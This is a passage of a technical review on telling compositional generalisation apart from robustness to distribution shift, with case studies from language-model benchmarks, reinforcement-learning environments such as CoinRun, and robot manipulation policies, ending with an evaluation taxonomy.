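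| More complex surroundings, with several changes at once | 70.0–95.0% | 0.0–10.1% |

An architecture designed for grids scored 90.1% with more objects but 0% on new pairs of operations. The two scores come from separate training runs on tasks that were not equally hard. For the tests with changed surroundings, each network learned only one sequence of operations, while for the composition tests it had to follow instructions for several. The difference in difficulty can't fully explain the gap, because another architecture scored 81.0% on familiar sequences but only 0.1% on new pairs.

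Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also found that networks sometimes carried out an operation from training instead of the one in the instruction, such as moving a shape right instead of up. This resembles the preference for familiar labels in the sketch test. The networks sometimes had trouble with the surroundings too, as the last row shows, so the experiment doesn't support a general claim that robustness is easier than recombination.

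Some methods may help with both abilities. *CRISP* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) presents an image classifier that recognises simple visual parts and the relations between them. It improved on existing methods for unseen styles by 7.9 points on a bird-recognition benchmark, where species differ in their combinations of parts, and by 1.2 points on a broader set of tests. These benchmarks measure domain generalisation, so the gains suggest that a model built around parts can be more robust, but not that it can handle new combinations of class and style.

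The two abilities are therefore most closely related when a model has to name the same objects in different styles. Both then depend on recognising the object despite its style, and in the sketch experiment more varied training data improved both by similar amounts. Even then, performance on the two can diverge if training ties a style to particular labels. They differ much more when the answer depends on the combination itself, as with a new pair of operations, because a network can learn to ignore changes in the surroundings without learning to apply the operations separately.

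## Can the two be separated in language models trained on most of the web?

In the experiments on sketches and abstract puzzles, researchers could separate recombination from robustness because they chose the training data. Developers of large language models rarely release their training data, and even a public training set is usually too big to check by hand. As a result, researchers often cannot tell whether a test contains unseen combinations, a distribution shift or neither.

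Researchers can still separate the two abilities relative to data they control, either by adding a final stage of training to an existing model or by training a small model from scratch. Some instead test the largest models on material that is rare online. The models are then less likely to have seen the material in training, but this leaves more doubt about what a score measures than controlling the data does.

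### Copies in different words

Evaluators usually look for contamination by searching the training data for the exact wording of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched instead for semantic duplicates, which pose the same task in different words. They searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3, covering all the data from its later training stages and 1% of the text from pretraining, the first and largest stage.

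They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. They defined duplicates broadly, counting training items that posed a more general problem or supplied the key insight. But they also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in data that Olmo 3's developers had used for reinforcement learning. The developers have since fixed this error.

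Training on duplicates of some benchmark questions can raise a model's scores on the benchmark's other questions too. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, while training on similar texts that were not duplicates made little difference. In a more realistic test, each question in one half had four duplicates per 10,000 training examples. Three models trained this way scored 10–11 points higher on the other half than models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse during training.

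How far such gains spread is less clear. Training on MuSR duplicates did not help on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance there, so TrueDetective is a poor test of this. Training on duplicates of the Python exercises raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%.

A question can therefore be new to a model even when its format and type of reasoning are familiar, just as a new sketch is easier for a model trained on other sketches. A duplicate can also supply the answer to an apparently new combination, as the equivalent programs did in the LiveCodeBench experiment.

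### Three kinds of new mathematics problem

Researchers can train a model further on known data and compare its performance before and after. For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 templates that generate mathematics problems and their answers, and used them to build matching training and test sets. The table gives one example for each of their three types of generalisation.

| Type | Training problems | Test problem |
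|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a dodecagon |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; find the real roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that a small set of letters can form, case by case | Count the n-letter words when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters |

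In the terms used so far, the exploratory test is a shift to values outside the training range, and the compositional test is an unseen combination. The transformative test requires a method that the training problems did not need. In the example, working through the cases becomes slow as n grows, so it is easier to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that use only one letter.

The researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, using 1,000 problems for each type of generalisation. In the exploratory tests, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy on Zebra Logic puzzles by 61 points in-distribution and 53 points out-of-distribution. The gains in geometry were 31 and 8 points. On the hardest level of greatest common divisor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% after training on the four easier levels.

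Training raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but most tests that combined two skills improved by only a few points or not at all. The best two pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. But accuracy on pattern matching, one of the separate skills, rose only from 6% to 22%, so problems that combined it with another skill would be difficult even for a model that was good at combining skills.

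Accuracy on most of the transformative tests stayed near zero. It rose noticeably on only one, by 10 points, and there the model was still using the familiar method on easy cases where it happened to work. Training can also make a model less flexible. On problems about the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy on the familiar kind by 56 points but lowered it on the transformative kind from 70% to 40%.

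These results show what the model gained from training on 1,000 problems, but not whether the combined problems were new to it. Qwen's pretraining data probably covered common divisors of polynomials. The practised skills also aren't always enough to find the answer. One test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. This has no real roots, so a model could find every real root of both polynomials and still miss it. As with the phrases in COGS, a failure may mean that the training problems left out something the model needed.

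Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, without further training. Their accuracy fell towards zero as problems became more complex. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the scores are out of date.

### Single operations and whole sequences

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested longer problems, changes in structure and new skills separately. Their tasks involve data structures, such as inserting a number into a list or deleting one. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of them, rewarding only correct final answers. Each version trained for 30 steps, with 128 problems per step and five attempts at each problem.

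Training on single operations did little to improve accuracy on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved accuracy on both sequences and single operations. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern. The gap between the two kinds of training was widest when the task was to split a list into parts, summarise each part and merge the results. All the versions were almost perfect at the individual steps, but as the lists grew, the version trained only on those steps soon fell to near-zero accuracy on the whole task.

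The version trained on sequences had more operations in its training data, since each problem contained several. This probably doesn't explain its advantage, because the two versions did about equally well on single operations.

Some of the difficulty comes from ordinary mistakes adding up. He and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that

P(wrong final answer) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single operations, and C measures how well those operations cover the situations that arise in a sequence. For a sequence of T operations, C is normally at least T. With the best possible coverage and a 1% error rate, a model could fail on up to 30% of 30-step sequences under the bound. If the errors were independent, it would fail on about 26%. A much higher failure rate would suggest that the model was encountering unfamiliar situations or could not carry results from one step to the next.

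The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30. For sequences, length sets both the initial size of the data structure and the number of operations. Accuracy fell much more on sequences than on single operations, which suggests that size alone was not the main problem.

The researchers tested structural shift with search trees that were more lopsided or more balanced than those in training, and graphs with more or fewer connections. The version trained on sequences beat the original model in every case, but by less on lopsided trees and sparse graphs. It improved only modestly on tasks that needed new skills, such as organising points in two dimensions instead of one, or extracting a data-structure problem from a story about booking appointments. Training directly on the two-dimensional tasks helped much more.

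A small trial suggests that the pattern extends to practical tasks. The researchers trained models on requests that needed either one call to a software function or several, using 300 examples of each kind. Training on single calls again transferred poorly to requests that needed several.

### A mirage in small models

Training a model from scratch removes any doubt about what it saw earlier. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* did this with strings of letters and two operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end. The models wrote out the intermediate result before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The table gives an example of each of the study's four levels, with the percentage of responses in which both the intermediate step and the answer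 were right.

| Level | Training sequences | Test sequence | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | rotate–rotate | rotate–rotate | 100% |
| Composition | rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 0.01% |
| Partly new | rotate–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% |
| Fully new | rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 0% |

Only the second row tests recombination. In the last two rows, "shift" never appeared in training, so the model could not learn what it does. Rotating twice also moves each letter 26 places, back to where it started, so every final answer in those two training sets matched the input.

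The composition result is a real failure, but the models were trained on only three pairs of operations and tested on the fourth. They got the intermediate step right every time but almost never the final answer. By contrast, the step-by-step models in the letter-substitution experiment described earlier handled new sequences almost perfectly after training on many more sequences. The failure therefore doesn't show that models can't recombine operations by writing out steps, since three pairs may have been too few to learn from. In a further experiment, the model learned the new sequence quickly when examples of it made up just 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

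The study also includes a clear case of composition equivalence. Rotating APPLE gives NCCYR, and shifting that gives CCYRN. Shifting first gives PPLEA, and rotating that also gives CCYRN. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got every final answer right but every intermediate step wrong.

The researchers argue that their findings extend to large models. They saw similar trends in models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters fine-tuned on the artificial data. But fine-tuning on a narrow task shows what a pretrained model learns from that task, and may reveal little about how it uses what it learned in pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that their letter strings may not capture the richness of natural language, and that they can't measure how much a test differs from a commercial model's undisclosed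 training data.

Their theory doesn't fill this gap. Like the bound from Ben-David and colleagues, it sets an upper limit on test error that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. If no test input could have occurred in training, that limit is at least twice the largest possible error, so it doesn't rule out any level of test error.

### Rare programming languages

Esoteric programming languages are deliberately strange and have little practical use. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like a play. In *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 public Python projects on GitHub, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. Developers have little commercial reason to train models on these languages.

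The benchmark tests models on the same 80 problems in different languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but none solved more than 11.2% in any esoteric language, even with up to five rounds of feedback from running their code. The benchmark's website, EsoLang-Bench, reported slightly better results for early coding agents, which reached 13.8% on Brainfuck.

Better agent set-ups soon beat these scores. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let models run code without limit, keep files between problems and submit up to three answers to each. The table compares GPT-5.4's best earlier results with the new ones.

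| Language | GPT-5.4, earlier tests | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 87.5% |

The low scores depended heavily on how the researchers ran the test. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the code they needed. When the researchers banned this strategy, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without written advice to use the strategy, but 64 when the researchers gave it working helper code.

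It is hard to say which ability the benchmark measures. Sorting numbers in Brainfuck could combine a familiar task and a familiar language in a way that was absent from the training data, but nobody outside the developer can check. The Shakespeare language, with 11 projects, is closer to a new domain. The languages are also hard by design, so models might do worse in them than in Python even with plenty of training data.

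The errors in the earlier tests suggest that several of these explanations apply. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs usually followed the language's grammar but often did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, Shakespeare and a fifth language, Unlambda, 70–100% of its attempts failed before the program started, which points to unfamiliar grammar. The drop from Python to an esoteric language is good evidence of sensitivity to a change of language, but not of an inability to recombine. The agents' later success shows they could use a familiar language to work in an unfamiliar one, though repeated feedback also let them learn during the test.

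### ARC-AGI puzzles and games

The tasks in the ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to be new without being obscure. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of short games without instructions or stated goals. The tasks rely on basic concepts, such as objects and their movement, so they come closer than esoteric languages do to testing new combinations of familiar parts.

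Scores have risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 competition, and the winning entry spent about $0.20 per task on computing. When ARC Prize (2026), which runs the benchmarks, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it reported scores of 0.26% for the leading AI systems and 100% for people. The next table shows scores from ARC Prize's *Results* for models listed in October and November 2026.

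| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

The two smaller models solve most of the grid puzzles but almost none of the games. The games also require exploration, memory and planning, so a low score on them is weak evidence that a model can't combine familiar concepts.

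Scores also depend on the test set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The games were equally new in both conditions, so the difference reflects how the model managed information. François Chollet, who introduced ARC-AGI, considers such general-purpose settings fair if evaluators clearly report them and their cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

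In its notes, Astra recorded objects, controls and plans in a compact code of its own. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. This suggests that it worked out the rules of each game efficiently. It is unclear how new those rules were to the model, because its training data may have included similar games. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

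### Solving open problems in mathematics

A model can't copy a solution that nobody has found, so open mathematical problems seem to avoid the question of training data, but it is hard to know whether a problem is still unsolved. Sharma and Chopra cite an early example, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), in which Feng and colleagues applied an AI system to 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. The system addressed 13 of them. Five of its solutions appeared to be new, and for the other eight it found solutions that had already been published.

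A new proof is strong evidence that a system can go beyond the answers in its training data. Most proofs also use several known results, so a correct one often involves recombining them. Such successes count against any claim that language models in general can't combine skills, whether that claim is based on a 7-billion-parameter model's results on OMEGA or a small model's failure with letter strings.

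A proof doesn't show how new its combination of methods is. The system might have joined two methods that nobody had used together, or adapted a proof of a similar theorem with few changes. Either result would be correct and valuable, but only the first would be clear evidence of compositional generalisation. To tell them apart, researchers would need to search the training data for related proofs, including ones that use different terms for the same idea.

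Success on open problems is also poor evidence about robustness. Mathematicians care whether a system can find a proof at all, and one success in many attempts may be enough. The 13 conjectures out of 700 don't give a useful measure of robustness, because open problems vary enormously in difficulty and there is no matching set of familiar problems to compare them with.

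## How does the distinction apply to agents acting in environments?

In a simulated environment, researchers can choose exactly what an agent encounters in training, which they can rarely do with a large language model. They can vary the friction of a floor or the position of a coin, withhold some settings from training, and test the agent on those. But an agent that fails may move badly or may move well towards the wrong goal, and both failures often produce the same score.

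### Contexts and zero-shot policy transfer

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It aims to learn a policy that maximises the return, which is the total reward over an episode, such as one attempt at a game level. The standard mathematical model, a Markov decision process, specifies the possible states and actions, the rewards, and the probabilities of each starting state and of what follows each action.

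A contextual Markov decision process adds a context, c, which stays the same throughout an episode. The context might be a friction value or the number (seed) from which a game generates a level. It determines the starting conditions, the rewards, how the environment responds to actions and what the agent can observe. The agent may or may not observe the context itself.

Kirk and colleagues use contexts to define zero-shot policy transfer. The agent trains on one set of contexts, and the goal is to maximise its average return on another:

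J(π) = E_test[R(π, c)]

Here R(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in context c. The generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = E_train[R(π, c)] − E_test[R(π, c)]

For agents, the generalisation gap is training reward minus test reward. This reverses the order used in supervised learning, because agents maximise reward whereas classifiers minimise error. Suppose agent A averages 90 in training and 70 in the test, while agent B averages 70 and 65. A does better in the test, but B has the smaller gap, so its training score is a better guide to how it will do elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues recommend comparing agents mainly by test performance and using the gap as a supplement.

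The definition rules out training in the test contexts, but it lets a policy with memory adapt within an episode. A walking robot could detect in its first few steps that the floor is slippery and change its gait. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) trained agents to do something similar by inferring a hidden context from what had happened so far.

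Kirk and colleagues call zero-shot generalisation a class of problems because the definition covers both same-distribution and shifted tests. They doubt that any method could improve results across the whole class, since a method that helps in some settings may hurt in others.

### Procgen's 200 levels

Procgen is a collection of video games in which a program generates each level from a seed. In the standard test, an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game and then plays levels from the game's full distribution. The test is zero-shot, but the 200 training levels are a random sample from that same distribution, so the test, like SCAN's random split, has no designed shift. A large generalisation gap shows that the agent learned details of its 200 levels that do not carry over to others.

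Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rely entirely on this kind of generation. Evaluators can choose only the seed, which has no meaningful structure. Level 4,071 might have more enemies than any training level, or a new arrangement of familiar ones, but they can't tell which from the seed. They can vary the number of training levels but can't test one factor at a time or easily confirm that a combination is new.

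Generated levels are still worth using, because a program can produce far more variety than a designer could by hand, which makes memorisation less useful. A random sample of levels gives a fair estimate of performance on the whole game. Testing on generated levels is also better than the older practice of testing agents in the same environment they trained in. Kirk and colleagues recommend that the researcher control the main factors and a program fill in the details. In MiniHack, for example, a researcher can specify a whole environment or leave parts of it to the generator.

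### Friction and gravity

An evaluator can test three kinds of generalisation separately by controlling factors of the environment. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains in some contexts where friction varies between 0.5 and 1 and gravity stays at 1, and in others where gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 and friction stays at 1. A grid of friction and gravity values shows where different test contexts fall.

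| | Friction 0.2 | Friction 0.5 | Friction 0.75 | Friction 1 | Friction 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gravity 1.5** | extrapolation | extrapolation | extrapolation | extrapolation | extrapolation |
| **Gravity 1** | extrapolation | interpolation | interpolation | interpolation | extrapolation |
| **Gravity 0.75** | extrapolation | unseen combination | unseen combination | interpolation | extrapolation |
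| **Gravity 0.5** | extrapolation | unseen combination | unseen combination | interpolation | extrapolation |
| **Gravity 0.2** | extrapolation | extrapolation | extrapolation | extrapolation | extrapolation |

Interpolation covers contexts within the region the agent trained on. In an unseen combination, each value lies within its training range, but the agent never encountered those values together in training. In extrapolation, at least one value lies outside its training range.

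Definitions of the middle region vary. Ndir and colleagues call a test interpolation if all its context values fall within the training limits, which could put friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 in the same category as friction 0.75 with gravity 1. Kirk and colleagues separate these two cases, but they describe the middle region as lying inside the convex hull of the training contexts, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Here the hull is a triangle that excludes their own example of friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5. It is simpler to ask whether each value, taken separately, appeared in training.

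An unseen combination of physical settings can be hard for the same reason as the missing cell in the earlier number grid. An object sliding on a level floor slows down at a rate equal to friction times gravity. If both are 1, the rate is 1, and halving either one gives 0.5. Halving both gives 0.25, but an agent that assumes the two effects add would predict 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, which means no slowing at all.

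In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) study generalisation when training and test contexts have different supports, which they call impossible without added structure. They assume the learner knows how a small change in context would alter the rewards and the environment's responses, and they use this to generate extra training data for nearby contexts. If these effects are smooth enough, the error in the estimated value of an action grows at most with the square of the distance from the training context.

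The approximation adds the effects of separate factors and ignores their interactions. For example, if the true slowing rate is friction times gravity and both start at 1, the approximation would predict 0.8 when both are 0.9, close to the true 0.81. When both are 0.5, it would predict 0 instead of 0.25. The error is 25 times as large in the second context, which is only five times as far from the starting values.

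### Planning for the worst dynamics

Robust reinforcement learning has a different objective. The designer specifies a set 𝒰 of possible dynamics, meaning ways the environment might respond to actions, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

max over π of [ min over T in 𝒰 of R(π, T) ]

Suppose one driving policy scores 100 on dry roads and 20 on ice, while a more cautious one scores 70 on both. If 90% of test roads are dry, the first averages 92 and does better in a zero-shot transfer test. The second does better under the robust objective, because its worst result is 70 instead of 20.

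As with distributionally robust optimisation, the result depends on what the designer puts in the set. A set that covers every pairing of friction and gravity between 0.5 and 1 includes low friction with low gravity. Training on that pairing in a simulator may make the agent more robust, but the pairing can then no longer test compositional generalisation, because the agent has already seen it.

### The coin at the end of the level

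CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, rewards an agent for collecting a coin after getting past obstacles and enemies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the hazards but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

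The reward rule was the same throughout, so this was not concept shift. The change was in which places had a coin:

| | Coin | No coin |
|---|---|---|
| **End of the level** | training | test |
| **Elsewhere** | test | training |

The test contains unseen combinations, because the agent had encountered coins and places away from the end, but never a coin in such a place. It also breaks a correlation, since reaching the end no longer brings a reward.

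The two training cells are also disconnected in the sense of the earlier theorems. "Collect the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward on every training level, so an agent can't learn from more such levels which goal its designers meant. The test is therefore a good way to find out which goal an agent learned, but a poor measure of whether it could learn to seek coins. Placing the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

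A single score does not separate the two abilities. For example, two agents might each collect the coin in 40% of test levels, but one falls into a pit in the other 60%, while the second always reaches the end and misses the coin in 60% of levels. The first needs to navigate better, while the second needs training levels where the coin is not always at the end. An evaluator can tell them apart by also recording how often each agent reaches the end. The cause of early deaths remains unclear, because an agent that falls into a pit may also have been heading for the wrong place.

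### Swapping skills and objects on a robot

Similar questions arise with general-purpose robot policies, many of which are vision-language-action models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models mostly learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from rewards, but an evaluator can still choose the object, room, lighting and robot for each episode.

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies a test by whether it changes what the robot sees, the instruction, or the movements the robot has to make. New lighting changes only the images. Asking the robot to rotate a bottle instead of picking it up changes the instruction and the movements, and a new robot arm changes the images and the movements. Rotating the bottle is an unseen combination only if the robot learned to rotate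 something else in training.

Gao and colleagues ran 885 trials on a real robot, with three models, four basic tasks and 55 variations. The models generally coped better with purely visual changes than with changes that required new movements, except when the camera moved. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also describes such policies as usually more sensitive to camera viewpoint and starting positions than to lighting and background. In Gao and colleagues' trials, scores on different visual tests were strongly correlated across models, at 0.84 on average, while scores on tests from different categories were almost unrelated, at 0.02. These correlations are rough because they come from only three models, but they don't support using a lighting test to predict how a robot will handle new actions.

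Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, directly tested unseen combinations of skill and object. In one of four scenarios, a robot learned to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards, from 16 demonstrations of each. The researchers then asked it to rotate the banana and move the carrot backwards. Each attempt could earn one point for handling the right object, one for using the right skill and one for completing the task.

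They compared their own model, w²VLA, with OTTER and with π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. They also report separate simulated tests that varied lighting, background and camera position. The table gives average scores for the real robot and success rates for the simulation.

| Model | Robot, familiar pairs | Robot, swapped pairs | Simulation, no change | New lighting | New background | New camera position |
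|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95.8% | 38.2% | 96.9% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 72.0% |
| OTTER | 93.8% | 30.6% | 77.2% | 70.8% | 68.6% | 49.1% |
| w²VLA | 95.1% | 91.7% | 88.6% | 87.0% | 87.5% | 9.8% |

On swapped pairs, π0.5 scored 38.2%, only slightly higher than the one point in three (33.3%) that a robot would earn by always handling the right object but doing nothing else correctly. π0.5 and OTTER usually chose the right object and then repeated the skill they had learned with it. As in CoinRun, each object had appeared with only one skill in training, so the models could ignore part of the instruction without making mistakes.

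w²VLA processes the object's location and the requested skill separately, and during training it often had to work without its detailed visual input. This made it harder to infer the skill from the object's appearance. But its use of image positions made it very sensitive to the camera. It did much better than π0.5 on swapped pairs and much worse when the camera moved, so a single "generalisation" score would have hidden a large difference in each direction.

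The comparison is limited because the real and simulated tests used different training data, and the π0.5 simulation results come from another paper. In the simulation, w²VLA also received the objects' exact positions. The swapped-pair averages come from 48 attempts per model, though a gap of more than 50 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

### The wrong task or no task?

A robot that fails may have misunderstood the instruction or dropped the object. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, try to separate these failures in simulation. Every scene allows several plausible tasks, so the robot can't guess what to do from the picture alone. Their language-following rate is

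L = S / (S + D)

S is the share of attempts that complete the requested task, and D is the share that complete a different one. We can use S and L to estimate how often the robot did the wrong task and how often it completed no task. The table gives these estimates for π0.5 with one arm, after training on 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks.

| Test | Right task | Language-following rate | Wrong task | No task |
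|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 62.8% | 87.6% | 9% | 28% |
| New object positions | 68.6% | 84.5% | 13% | 19% |
| New examples of familiar objects | 55.4% | 76.9% | 17% | 28% |
| Unseen combinations of familiar subtasks | 46.7% | 81.5% | 11% | 43% |
| New kinds of object | 26.4% | 44.1% | 33% | 40% |

With new kinds of objects, the robot did the wrong task much more often, which suggests that it couldn't match the instruction to the right object. With unseen combinations, the robot completed no task in most of the additional failures. These failures are harder to interpret because the robot may have misunderstood the instruction, handled an object badly, or both.

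We also can't attribute the whole drop from 62.8% to 46.7% to recombination. Some of the new combinations were longer than the training tasks, and only the tests of new positions and new examples had matching familiar tasks for comparison. The success rate for new positions was higher than the overall rate for familiar tasks because that test used an easier set of tasks, but on matched tasks, performance generally fell when positions changed.

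Wilcox and colleagues also gave GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose language model, tools for controlling a two-armed robot without training it on their demonstrations. It completed 41.2% of the "familiar" tasks, 34.7% of the "unseen combinations" and 52.4% of the tasks with "new" kinds of object. These labels describe the tasks relative to the other models' training data. GPT-6.1 Sol had not been trained on any of the tasks, so its lower score on combinations shows that they were harder for it, not newer.

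### New tasks, rooms and hardware

*LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 policies on a simulated humanoid robot and scored new tasks and visual changes separately. The best policy on familiar tasks, XR-1, fell from 80.2% to an average of 69.0% when the researchers changed features such as textures, lighting and the camera, but to 25.2% on new tasks in familiar rooms. Another policy, DM0.5, did slightly better under visual changes, at 70.2%, but reached only 16.6% on new tasks. A new task may need a skill or object that was absent from training, so it is not necessarily an unseen combination of familiar ones. Scores in new rooms were at most 15.5%, but that test also used new tasks, so it doesn't measure the effect of the room alone.

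Some robotics papers describe robustness tests as tests of compositional generalization. *RoboAug* (2026) reports a "compositional generalization evaluation" that combines three unseen backgrounds, four lighting conditions and three distracting objects. These are all nuisance factors, so a good score would show that the robot can cope with several visual changes at once, but not that it can apply a familiar skill to a different object.

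*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested a later model from Physical Intelligence in new rooms, on new hardware and on new tasks, and reported the results separately. In the hardware test, the model folded shirts with a pair of large robot arms for which it had no laundry data. It did about as well as ten experienced human operators folding shirts with those arms for the first time. The folding demonstrations came from smaller robots, so the test was a new combination of a familiar task and familiar hardware. It was also a shift in dynamics, because the larger arms needed a different grasp.

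For some new tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person told the robot what to do step by step. Success shows that the model can carry out unfamiliar steps, but the person has already worked out how to combine them. The researchers later used such coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions, which let the robot do the tasks by itself. Because the system now had training data for those tasks, its success was no longer zero-shot in the same sense.

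Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the breadth of their training data generally makes it hard to measure how new an instruction is. Their clearest tests ask for the opposite of what the data usually show. In one, the robot had learned to move food from a fridge to a microwave, and the researchers had collected no demonstrations of the reverse. Asking for the reverse creates an unseen combination and breaks a correlation, as moving the coin did. π0.7 did much better than earlier models on such requests, but on this one it depended on a separate image generator, trained partly on web data, to show it what the next stage should look like. The result is therefore evidence about the two models together, and doesn't show that the robot policy could have recombined the steps from the instruction alone.

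## How should an evaluation be designed and reported to keep the two apart?

An ordinary results table doesn't separate the ability an evaluator meant to test from the change they made to the data, so a robotics paper can describe a test of new lighting and backgrounds as "compositional". In *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2023) ask NLP researchers to record the two separately. Recording both makes a score easier to interpret, but the score isolates one ability only if the evaluator also withheld the right data and made the right comparisons.

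### The taxonomy and its evaluation cards

The taxonomy describes each experiment on five axes.

| Axis | Question | Main values |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why run the test? | Practical use; comparison with people; whether the model learned the intended task; fairness |
| Type of generalisation | What should the model be able to do? | Compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness |
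| Type of shift | Which part of P(X, Y) changes? | Covariate, label, full, assumed |
| Source of the shift | Where do the data come from? | Natural differences, natural data split artificially, one generated dataset, all data generated |
| Locus | Between which stages does the shift occur? | For example, training and testing, or pretraining and testing |

"Assumed" means that researchers claimed a shift without checking that it occurred. "Label shift" here means a change in P(Y | X), which earlier sections called concept shift.

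Two tests can involve the same type of shift but measure different types of generalisation. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, the preprint of the same review, lists both COGS and HANS under covariate shift. COGS tests composition, while HANS tests robustness by checking whether a model relies on shortcuts when judging if one sentence follows from another.

Researchers can summarise their experiments on an evaluation card, a small grid where they mark the value for each axis. The card in *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (2023) lists compositional generalisation, covariate shift, natural data with an artificial split, and a shift between training and testing.

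The preprint classifies 619 experiments from 449 papers. The vast majority involve covariate shift, so readers can learn little from that entry alone about what a test measures. Compositional studies mostly use fully generated data, but robustness studies hardly ever do. Comparing the two literatures may therefore mean comparing artificial data with natural data. The difference matters because Sun and colleagues compared compositionality benchmarks and found an average agreement (τ) of only 0.19 between artificial datasets and those written by people.

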